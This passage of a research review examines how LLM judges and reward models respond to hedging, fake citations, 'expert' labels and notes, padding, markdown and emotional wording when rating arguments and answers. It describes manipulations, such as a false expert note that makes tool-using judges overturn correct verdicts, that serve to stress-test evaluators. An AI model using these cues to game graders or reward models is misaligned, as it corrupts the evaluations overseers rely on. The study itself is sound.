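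Spelling out the criteria for each kind of quality in the prompt made little difference. Llama-70B's average Spearman correlation rose from .441 to .465 with the criteria, while that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B fell from .466 to .443. The models could reply only with a verdict, so they could not work through the criteria in writing. None of the prompts told the models to disregard the other kinds of quality, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might have mistaken confident phrasing for good logic.

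The human judgments are also uncertain, because only one crowdworker judged each pair. The quality check was that at least 95% of a crowdworker's earlier tasks had been approved. With 22 comparisons per argument, occasional mistakes should largely average out in the rankings. But without second opinions, we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. If they would have agreed 55% of the time, 53% agreement is close to the human level, but if they would have agreed 90% of the time, it is far below. Mistakes that many crowdworkers share, such as taking fluent writing for good logic, wouldn't average out.

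### Debate speeches with fifteen raters each

Using more raters per text reduces random error in the average human score. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening debate speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that it was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic". The best model, GPT-4.1, reached a Kendall correlation of .66 with the average human score. This is much higher than the .33 for Llama-70B on short arguments, but the steadier human scores and the wide range of quality among the speeches may explain part of the difference.

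Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and computer systems produced the rest. One system, a version of the early language model GPT-2 trained on speeches, wrote continuous prose with weak arguments. Others strung together arguments written by people, so their arguments were better but their text was choppier. Qwen2.5-72B gave the GPT-2 speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average, although it rated the expert debaters about as highly as people did. A judge that mainly rewarded flow would probably have rated the GPT-2 speeches higher. The gap between Qwen's ratings and people's was smaller for at least one of the systems that strung together human arguments.

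This might mean that the model gave less credit for smooth but empty prose than the human raters did. But the GPT-2 speeches were also badly written. One of them proposes a tax "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel", which is unclear as well as illogical. Each speech has only one overall score, so the effects of bad logic and bad writing can't be separated. A measure based on matching human scores would also treat the model's harsher marks as errors, even if the human raters had been too generous.

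Five of the best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. The experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, with repeated words and unfinished thoughts, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, numbered arguments and a summary. Sternlicht and colleagues note that this difference in style may explain some of the preference. They had no human ratings of the new speeches for comparison.

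In a separate analysis, they grouped the reasons judges gave for their scores. Common reasons included strong arguments, support for the topic and a coherent opening, which mix logic with presentation. Even a judge that mentioned only strong arguments might have been responding to something else, since a model can give a plausible reason that didn't determine its score.

### Predicting a change of mind

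A reader who changes their mind is the most direct evidence that an argument was persuasive. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion for others to challenge and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, matched 3,016 successful replies with 3,016 unsuccessful ones to the same posts. They assigned eight models the role of the original poster and had them classify whether each reply changed the poster's view. Agreement with the posters beyond chance, measured by kappa, ranged from .079 for GPT-4o-mini to .178 for OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5, whose classifications differed from the posters' on 41% of replies.

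The models had similar error rates but judged the replies very differently. Because half of the replies had succeeded, one can calculate from the published errors how often each model accepted successful replies (its true positive rate) and unsuccessful ones (its false positive rate), and then use these rates to calculate discriminability and the criterion.

| Model and role | True positive rate | False positive rate | d' | c |
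|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as poster | 38% | 27% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as poster | 57% | 44% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as poster | 84% | 75% | 0.31 | −0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as observer | 24% | 17% | 0.23 | 0.83 |

When playing the poster, the three models were equally poor at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones, and differed almost entirely in how readily they accepted a reply. The last row comes from a second experiment, in which the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers. All eight models accepted fewer replies in that role. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite went from accepting most replies to rejecting most of them, but remained poor at telling which ones had succeeded. Someone using its acceptance rate to measure how persuasive the replies were would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the two prompts.

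The low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models judged arguments badly. Whether a poster changes their mind depends partly on things that aren't in the text, such as what they already know and whether they read the reply. Some posters may also have changed their minds later in the discussion, and the researchers would have counted the first reply as a failure. The study didn't have people attempt the same predictions, so the best achievable score is unknown. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a way of judging that language models share, but sensible outsiders might also agree with one another more than with individual posters.

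The posters and the models also responded to somewhat different features of the replies. Longer replies did better with both. Replies with more definitive words, such as "certainly" and "nothing", were slightly more likely to persuade the posters (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no association), but these words had no clear association with persuading the models (1.01). Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded the posters 42% of the time and the models 24%, though there were only about 60 such replies.

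### Why agreement with people cannot settle the question

In the ChangeMyView study, a model that ignored definitive wording would agree somewhat less with the posters. This penalty is fair when the task is to predict persuasion, but it is a problem when researchers use agreement with people to show that a model can judge logic, because the human labels may mix logic with style.

If crowdworkers asked to rate logic responded equally to reasoning and polish, and the two were uncorrelated in the texts, a judge that perfectly tracked either one and ignored the other would correlate with their ratings at 1/√2, or about .71. A judge that mixed the two exactly as the crowdworkers do would correlate at 1, so a developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would choose the one that reproduced the crowdworkers' mistake. In real texts, good reasoning and good writing often go together, which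 would make the three judges even harder to tell apart.

Adding more raters makes the average score more stable but doesn't remove a bias they share. Experts may be better at separating the two qualities, but their scores for the two are highly correlated, so it's unclear how much better. Clearer definitions didn't increase agreement much either. In the study by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, students given simplified definitions agreed with each other about as poorly as experts did.

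None of these five studies included a more direct test, which would use pairs like the plain bus argument with the comparison streets and the polished one without them. A researcher could ask a model, in separate prompts, which argument is logically stronger and which is rhetorically stronger. A model that separates the two should pick the plain argument for logic and, for an audience that likes confident prose, the polished one for rhetoric. Over many such pairs, each shown in both orders, a model with a strong halo effect would tend to pick the same argument for both questions.

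## Do confident wording and cited authority raise a model's rating?

The polished bus argument begins with "Let there be no doubt", which makes the writer sound sure but adds no evidence. Linguists call phrases that show how sure a writer is epistemic markers. They include strengtheners, such as "certainly" and "I am confident that", and weakeners, or hedges, such as "I think" and "I'm not sure, but". In most experiments, hedges lower the ratings, but strengtheners rarely raise them and sometimes lower them too. A judge that simply rewarded confidence would instead score strengthened text highest, plain text next and hedged text lowest.

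### The penalty for hedging

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether confident or hesitant wording affects a model's verdict, using a dataset called EMBER. Its first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, along with human verdicts on whether each answer was right. GPT-4o added a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty to each answer, using the 20 of each kind that language models produce most often, and human annotators corrected unnatural wording. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and had to call that version correct or incorrect. It could check the answer against the reference, so it didn't need to rely on how confident the answer sounded.

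Five models served as judges. The table shows results for three of them on 1,000 GPT-4 answers, of which 844 were correct. Discriminability (d') and the criterion (c) follow from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strengthened | 91.2% | 16.7% | 2.32 | −0.19 |
| | Plain | 92.7% | 17.9% | 2.37 | −0.27 |
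| | Hedged | 73.7% | 11.4% | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Strengthened | 90.1% | 38.4% | 1.58 | −0.50 |
| | Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% | 1.56 | −0.86 |
| | Hedged | 47.8% | 12.8% | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Strengthened | 86.5% | 8.6% | 2.47 | 0.13 |
| | Plain | 86.5% | 8.3% | 2.49 | 0.14 |
| | Hedged | 88.5% | 11.5% | 2.40 | 0.00 |

Hedging made GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B accept far fewer answers, and it also made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may have become worse at this because the hedges varied in strength. "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" sounds almost like a refusal to answer, while "I think" hardly changes the message, so hedging probably made some right answers seem much weaker than others. Strengtheners also made Llama-3-8B accept fewer answers, but didn't affect its ability to tell right from wrong. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers when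 they were hedged. The effects were smaller on the Bing chatbot's answers, where hedging reduced the share of right answers that GPT-4o accepted from 88.9% to 82.3%.

The second part of EMBER is pairwise, with 823 instructions that each have a right and a wrong response. The researchers tested all nine pairings of plain, strengthened and hedged versions of the two responses. GPT-4o picked the right response in 93.3% of pairs when both were plain, 90.9% when only the right response had a strengthener, and 88.3% when only the right response had a hedge. Llama-3-8B's figures for the same conditions were 77.0%, 67.4% and 46.8%, the last of which is below chance. Since pairwise judging has no threshold for acceptance, the strengtheners and hedges must have changed how good the responses seemed.

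When the right response was hedged, all five judges picked it more often if the wrong response was strengthened than if it was plain. Llama-3-8B, for example, picked the right response in 52.2% of pairs when the wrong one was strengthened and 46.8% when it was plain. The judges may have marked down strengthened responses for clumsy wording rather than for confidence. One of these responses reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

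Lee and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 of the factual answers, with three annotators for each wording. The annotators were 87.3% accurate on plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. Hedging reduced GPT-4o's overall accuracy on GPT-4's answers from 91% to 76%, so this is good evidence that it affects people with a reference answer less than it affects GPT-4o. But 100 answers are too few to show whether people do better than Llama-3-70B, the less affected of the two Llama judges, whose accuracy on the same answers fell by only about one point.

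Hedging strongly affected even this judge when the responses were closer in quality. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's outputs to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's outputs. In the 823 test pairs, hedging the right response had reduced the judge's accuracy only from 88.5% to 72.0%. One response in each of those pairs was wrong, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo often both give acceptable responses, so wording can affect the judge's choice more.

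### Newer judges and reward models

EMBER's judges are several generations old, but the asymmetry persists in newer models. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed confident and hedged rewrites of 504 research papers. The researchers then edited the rewrites further, using dictionaries of hedges and "boosters", another name for strengtheners. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models. So did adding boosters to the hedged versions, perhaps because a sentence with both "may" and "clearly" sounds confused. Removing boosters from the confident versions made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave higher scores to the versions that kept them.

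Some of the penalty for hedging here may be fair. "The method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", so adding hedges can change a paper's contribution as well as its tone.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested models as assessors of job interviews. Confident answers scored 3.276 on average and hedged ones 2.610, and every model gave hedged answers lower scores. This comparison can't separate a reward for confidence from a penalty for hedging, but the EMBER results suggest that the penalty accounts for most of the difference.

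The penalty could do more damage in a reward model, a model judge whose scores are used to train another model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a competent reward model should rank four kinds of answer:

right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

Researchers added expressions of uncertainty to the beginning of answers and found that every reward model they tested preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, although the hedged ones should score higher because they warn the reader. Hedging the right answer also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a model on such scores teaches it to leave out expressions of uncertainty, even when its answer is wrong.

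According to the review of earlier work in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Leng and colleagues (2025) added a numerical statement of confidence to otherwise identical responses, and reward models gave higher scores when the number was higher. This seems to show a reward for certainty, but a low number is also a kind of hedge, so the result could reflect the same penalty for hedging.

*Reward Bias Substitution* traces the problem to the human raters whose preferences train reward models, since several studies have found that these raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty. This seems to conflict with EMBER, where the annotators were even-handed, but the difference may be that they had a reference answer. Raters who must judge for themselves which answer is right have more reason to rely on how confident each answer sounds.

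### Citations and expert labels

A writer can also sound more authoritative by citing a source or claiming expertise. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of citations as one of twelve tests in CALM, a framework for finding biases in model judges. The test used 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets. A language model invented a plausible source, such as a book with an author, year and page number, and added it to one answer in each pair. The judge compared the original pair twice and the altered pair once. The share of verdicts that changed between the two original comparisons measures how inconsistent the judge is without the citation, and the citation's effect is any additional share that changed when it was added.

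| Judge | Changed on a plain repeat | Changed with a fake citation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 33.8% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 22.1% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 13.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% | 1.0 |

GPT-4-turbo changes about one verdict in seven when a fake citation is added, but it changes nearly as many when it judges the same pairs again, unaltered. With only 150 pairs, the difference between these two rates could be chance for GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5, but it is too large to be chance for ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B.

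The measure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show by itself that the cited answers gained. But in Ye and colleagues' case studies, the judges' written reasons for favouring an answer included its citations. Fake web addresses changed fewer verdicts than fake quotations or book references did.

Labels can have a similar effect without any trace in the judge's reasons. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah labelled pairs of answers with their supposed authors and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it had the label "Expert" and the second had "Unknown" than when the labels were the other way round. The difference between "Human" and "Unknown" was 7 points. GPT-4o's justifications never mentioned the labels, so someone who checked only the justifications would have missed the effect. (*The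 Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gives the same figures for these comparisons, so it is not an independent replication.)

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims paired with real or fabricated citations. Both kinds of citation increased the models' hallucinations, or fabricated statements, compared with prompts without citations. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Misplaced trust in citations does not fully explain this result, because it should have led to the largest increase for false claims. The prestige of the cited journal or other venue made almost no difference.

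### When the judge has checked the evidence

In the studies of citations and labels, the judge could only read. A judge that can check the facts for itself should rely less on an expert's word. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that could use tools to run code, query databases, open files or search the web. The judges had to decide whether AI agents had completed tasks such as reorganizing files, moving customer records into a database or repairing software. Separate automatic checks provided the true answer for each task.

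Four judges assessed about 980 attempts each, three times per attempt without any hint, and the researchers took each judge's majority verdict. The judges then assessed each attempt three more times with a note in their instructions claiming that a domain expert had reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore false whenever the judge's first majority verdict was right.

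| Judge | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Across the twenty combinations of judge and dataset, the note overturned between 3% and 77% (36 of 47) of the judge's correct verdicts, with an average of 31%. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, became the least accurate with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, but it had also produced the attempts in two of the five datasets and may have been less likely to rule against its own work. On the other three datasets, the note overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Opus's.

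All four judges changed wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, so the evidence still had some influence. Some verdicts would also have changed on a fresh run without a note, as they did in CALM, although taking the majority of three runs reduces this. Random variation can't explain most of the effect. Even with the note, Sonnet changed only 10 of its 393 right verdicts on one set of software repairs, which suggests its verdicts there were very stable.

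In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records were in the database and passed the attempt. When told in a note that an expert had found a failure, the judge ran much the same checks and again found all 200 records, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the attempt. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, and a panel of three models classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes this way. The other two judges more often stopped checking too early or invented evidence for the expert's view. These proportions are rough because models did the classifying and the figures combine several kinds of question. On whether the task had succeeded, over-trust accounted for only 46% of harmful changes across all four judges, and invented evidence for 33%.

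Brown and colleagues then varied the note to find out what made it effective. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts and a list of possible error types, with a note claiming that all the types were present. When the note credited this claim to a domain expert, Sonnet marked 80% of the types it had originally left unmarked. The figure was 62% when the note named no source, 54% when it cited an automated checker and 38% when it cited an earlier model judge. Much of the effect therefore comes from the assertion itself, and naming a weak source can make the assertion less effective than naming none. Notes that only asked Sonnet to check for the errors had far less influence (22% to 24%).

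In the same experiment, hedging again had a larger effect than certainty. Adding "definitely" to the automated checker's claim raised the figure from 54% to 62%, while adding "possibly" lowered it to 22%.

### When references make no difference

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) reached a different conclusion about cited authority. They collected web pages on both sides of contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model the question and two conflicting paragraphs, one for "yes" and one for "no", and told it to answer using only that text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of comparisons in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. Each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, and each pair was shown in both orders.

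Another model then edited the "yes" paragraphs, for example by adding scientific references or making the tone more objective or more confident. Because any edit might change the win rate slightly, Wan and colleagues compared these versions with paragraphs that had only "Thanks for reading!" added at the end. The references, objective tone and confidence had neutral to negative effects. Paragraphs won more often when they began by stating that they were about the question, followed by the question itself. This opening adds no evidence, so the models were still responding to superficial features, in this case fairly crude signs of relevance.

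The result for confidence fits the other studies, in which strengtheners rarely helped. The studies conflict on authority, which may be partly because they asked models different questions. Ye and colleagues asked which answer was better, so a judge could count a citation as a merit. Wan and colleagues asked what was true about aspartame. When they asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, the ratings had little correlation with the win rates. So a reference might well raise a paragraph's rating without changing the model's answer to the question.

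The texts also differed in length. The web paragraphs averaged 365 words and often already contained studies, figures and named experts, so one more reference would add little. A citation or hedge stands out more in a one-sentence answer. The models' age is another possible explanation, because Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023.

Unlike a scientific reference, the expert's note in Brown and colleagues' study also told the judge the verdict. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about as much effect as a neutral note of the same length. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, one of the edits that raised win rates added a single sentence making the paragraph's position obvious. The models in both studies may have been responding mainly to a plain statement of the answer. This would also explain the asymmetry between hedges and strengtheners, since a hedge makes the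 statement less clear, while a strengthener adds little to one that is already clear. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because changing only the named source raised the note's effect from 38% to 80%, and the "Expert" label influenced GPT-4o's verdicts without stating any answer.

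## Do length, fluency and emotion raise a model's rating?

The polished bus argument differs from the plain one in both length and confidence. When experimenters vary one cue at a time, some model judges rate padded text higher than the shorter version, while others rate it the same or lower. Formatting can have a stronger effect than padding. Emotional wording usually doesn't change the verdict, but when it does, it can hurt an argument as well as help it.

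### Length

A longer argument may contain more evidence or only more words. The plain bus argument could be extended with "The rise began in the month the bus started running", which makes the conclusion more probable, or with "It is worth pausing to consider what this means", which doesn't. A judge of logical quality should give credit only for the sentence about timing. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text beyond what its content justifies.

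Early model judges seemed to be biased towards longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Saito and colleagues (2023) and Dubois and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. But it also describes an analysis that attributes most of this advantage to the extra information in longer answers, in which case the judges may have been partly right to favour them.

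*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated padding from information with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a language model had expanded one answer to almost three times its length without adding facts, so the right verdict was a tie. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. The bias score is the share of padded pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Three of the five judges favoured padding, Llama 3.3 70B most strongly (+0.44). If it never declared a tie, it chose the longer answer 72% of the time. GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) scored close enough to zero that, with 50 pairs, the difference could be chance.

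All five judges picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the other pairs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which gave no bonus for padding, still recognized when a longer answer was better. Llama's result is little evidence of the same ability, because a judge that only counted words would do just as well.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's. They used 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human verdicts, and correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge and was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B.

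The two results for Llama may be compatible. The MT-Bench answers differ in content, so a judge usually has a better reason than length to prefer one of them. Soumik's padded pairs had the same content, so there was little besides length to base a preference on. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, fits this explanation. When people had rated two answers as equally good, every model significantly preferred the longer one. But such ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias did little harm to the judges' overall ranking of the systems that gave the answers. The correlation could also hide a bias, as it could in any natural text, for example if the longer answers were better on average but the judge disliked length.

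In some newer reward models, the preference for longer answers has reversed. *One Bias After Another* tested them on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, after a language model had rewritten some solutions to at least two or three times their length. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution higher.

| Reward model | Right solution is the short one | Right solution is the long one |
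|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa does no better than guessing when the right solution is the short one. The other four models all do better when the right solution is short than when it is long. Some of that difference may reflect good judgment, because a long wrong solution that shows every step can make the mistake easier to find.

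Those experiments all compared two answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had six judges score answers one at a time, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rewrote good answers to 50 questions in eleven ways, including adding detail, making them longer and making their tone more emotional. Almost every kind of rewrite scored lower on average than the original answers. Extra length lowered GPT-4o's average score only from 9.12 to 8.78, while a factual error lowered it to 4.00. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to judge, gave the more detailed answers an average of 8.82 and the longer ones 8.80.

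Gao and colleagues conclude that well-prompted judges can tell informative content from verbosity, but their study is weak evidence that judges give no credit for length. They chose the questions whose original answers GPT-4o scored highest, so the rewrites had little room to score higher. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the procedure. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9, yet GPT-4o's reported average for the rewrites with irrelevant or incorrect references was 3.94.

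### Fluency and formatting

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested what affects judges' ratings by making good answers worse. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and the score reflects how often the model wins. They altered all of the highest-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

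| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers changed the facts by hand. GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions not to alter or remove any factual claims.

The judge penalized a sarcastic tone seven times as heavily as a false statement, which is alarming. Some of that penalty is fair, because the judge was comparing chatbots' answers and users have good reason to dislike an obnoxious chatbot. Extreme compression can also remove explanations that a reader needs, even if every fact survives. The small penalty for errors may mean that the judge didn't detect them, since nobody gave it the correct facts, rather than that it detected them and gave them little weight. The repetitive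 wording comes closest to a test of fluency, and the judge penalized it less than the single wrong fact.

Feuer and colleagues also had four judges score models' answers on five criteria and give an overall preference. Across the models, style scores correlated with overall scores at .999 on average, compared with .881 for correctness and .114 for conciseness. A halo effect could produce the same correlation, so this doesn't show that style determined the overall scores.

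Formatting is easier to change without changing the content. Soumik paired answers in plain prose with versions in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge would again call every pair a tie. Soumik used the same kind of score and the same judges as for padding, so the two effects are directly comparable.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
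|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Markdown had a much larger effect than padding on three of the judges and about the same effect on Llama, while GPT-4o hardly responded to either. Claude Sonnet 4's results show that a judge that resists one cue may not resist another. The comparison holds only for these texts, because heavier padding or lighter formatting might have changed which cue had the larger effect.

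Some preference for markdown would be reasonable if it made the answers easier to follow, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough because there were so few people and pairs, but it is far below the highest model figure.

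None of these experiments shows whether grammatical errors or non-native phrasing lower the rating of equally good reasoning. The repetitive wording in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues imitates a small vocabulary, but not mistakes. A direct test could compare the plain bus argument with "Shop sales rose on streets with new bus and not on comparable streets without it, so bus probably raised sales." The evidence is the same and the meaning is still clear, so a judge of logical quality should rate the two equally. The test would have to use only harmless errors, because a mistake that made a premise ambiguous would justify a lower rating. Where model judges grade essays, a penalty for harmless errors would fall mainly on people writing in a second language.

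### When emotion is relevant

Some researchers who build fallacy detectors treat every emotional appeal as a fallacy. Chen and colleagues object that an emotion can be justified, as fear is if the house is burning. The fire is a reason both to be afraid and to leave, so someone who frightens the occupants by describing the flames is giving them a good argument for leaving. The same description would give them no reason to think that a neighbour had started the fire.

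So a judge has to ask whether the facts that justify the emotion also support the conclusion. A shopkeeper's despair at the prospect of losing the new bus has some bearing on whether the city should keep it, but almost none on whether the bus raised sales. An emotion can even be part of the evidence. If a woman on trial for killing her partner claims self-defence, her account of her terror is relevant because the jury has to consider whether she feared for her life.

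A judge that responds to emotional text is not necessarily making a mistake. To show that it is, an experiment has to change the emotion without changing the facts.

### Adding and removing emotion

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tried to do this with 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, mostly from parliamentary debates. Each pair had one emotional and one unemotional argument for the same side of the same topic. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one. Crowdworkers checked 50 of the rewrites and rated their similarity in content to the originals 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 5 meant that only the style or tone differed.

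Five people then judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, with ties allowed. They saw the original pair and three altered ones: the calmed version of the emotional argument against the calm original, the emotional original against the heightened version of the calm argument, and the two rewrites against each other. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, which would have made the purpose obvious and might have led them to answer according to their beliefs about whether emotion *should* count. Chen and Eger counted a positive effect if an argument did worse after losing emotion or better after gaining it, and a negative effect if the reverse happened.

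People's judgments stayed the same in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. Positive effects were more common than negative ones by about 8 percentage points in the parliamentary debates, and the two were equally common in arguments from an online debate site. In a collection of German arguments on topics such as health, law and finance, negative effects were about twice as common as positive ones (30% versus 14%). Chen and Eger suggest that those topics often call for factual evidence, which makes emotion less useful or even harmful.

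The share of unchanged judgments is a crude measure. If one argument is much better than the other, a change of tone can make an argument slightly more or less convincing without changing which one wins. Some judgments would also change if the same person saw the same pair twice. These random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so the gap between positive and negative effects is a better guide to emotion's overall influence. By that measure, emotion helps a little in parliament and hurts among the German arguments.

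Eleven language models judged the same pairs, and their overall pattern was similar to people's. Their verdicts stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of cases, and positive effects outnumbered negative ones for every model except Qwen2.5-7B. But the models matched people poorly on individual arguments. Their macro F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, were between .32 and .49, and guessing among the three outcomes would score about .33. A model may therefore respond to emotion about as often as people do, but in different arguments.

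The prompt also influenced two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-0.5B. When its sample answer mentioned a logical fallacy, emotion made arguments less convincing to both models more often than it made them more convincing. The sample answer may have led them to treat emotion as a fallacy. The models were always asked which argument was more convincing, so none of these results shows that emotion affects how a model judges logic.

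Chen and Eger did not distinguish between emotions, which can affect people differently. In a 2026 experiment, 395 students rated arguments that appealed to positive emotions as stronger than neutral arguments or those that appealed to negative emotions. In the human study by Chen and colleagues, which used only fallacious arguments, readers found an argument more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment than when they felt nothing in particular. Readers who felt an emotion may already have been more sympathetic to the argument, so this is only a correlation. On average, the emotional versions of the arguments were only slightly more convincing than the originals. Particular emotions could therefore have larger effects than the average across all of them.

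### Defendants who address a jury

The effect of emotion is harder to isolate in courtroom speeches, because a defendant who expresses fear or regret usually also describes what happened. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, studied such speeches with JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases in which the right verdict is debatable. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case has two alternative defendants with different backgrounds and twelve jurors with different political leanings. Twenty models played every juror, once without a statement from the defendant and once with a statement of about fifteen sentences that asked for sympathy, justified the act or expressed remorse. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000.

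Each verdict has a severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious charge). The table shows how the statement changed the verdicts of five of the models.

| Model | Lighter | Harsher | Unchanged | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | 80% | −0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 7% | 86% | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 78% | +0.39 |
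| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | 70% | +0.59 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 are the two extremes among the twenty models. The statements were meant to help the defendant, but they made the average verdict harsher for fifteen models and more lenient for five. Between 68% and 86% of each model's verdicts did not change. Switching to a different criminal charge is a much bigger step than preferring a different argument, so one can't conclude that emotion matters less here than in the experiment by Chen and Eger.

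A further analysis suggests that emotion was not the reason for the harsher verdicts. The lawyer had rated each statement's emotional force and remorse from 1 to 5, and Wu estimated how each rating related to the change in severity. With a modest majority of the models, more emotional statements got better results for the defendant than less emotional ones. Remorse helped with a sizeable minority of the models and made no clear difference with half of them. How well the defendant's background suited the juror's politics mattered more than either emotion or remorse.

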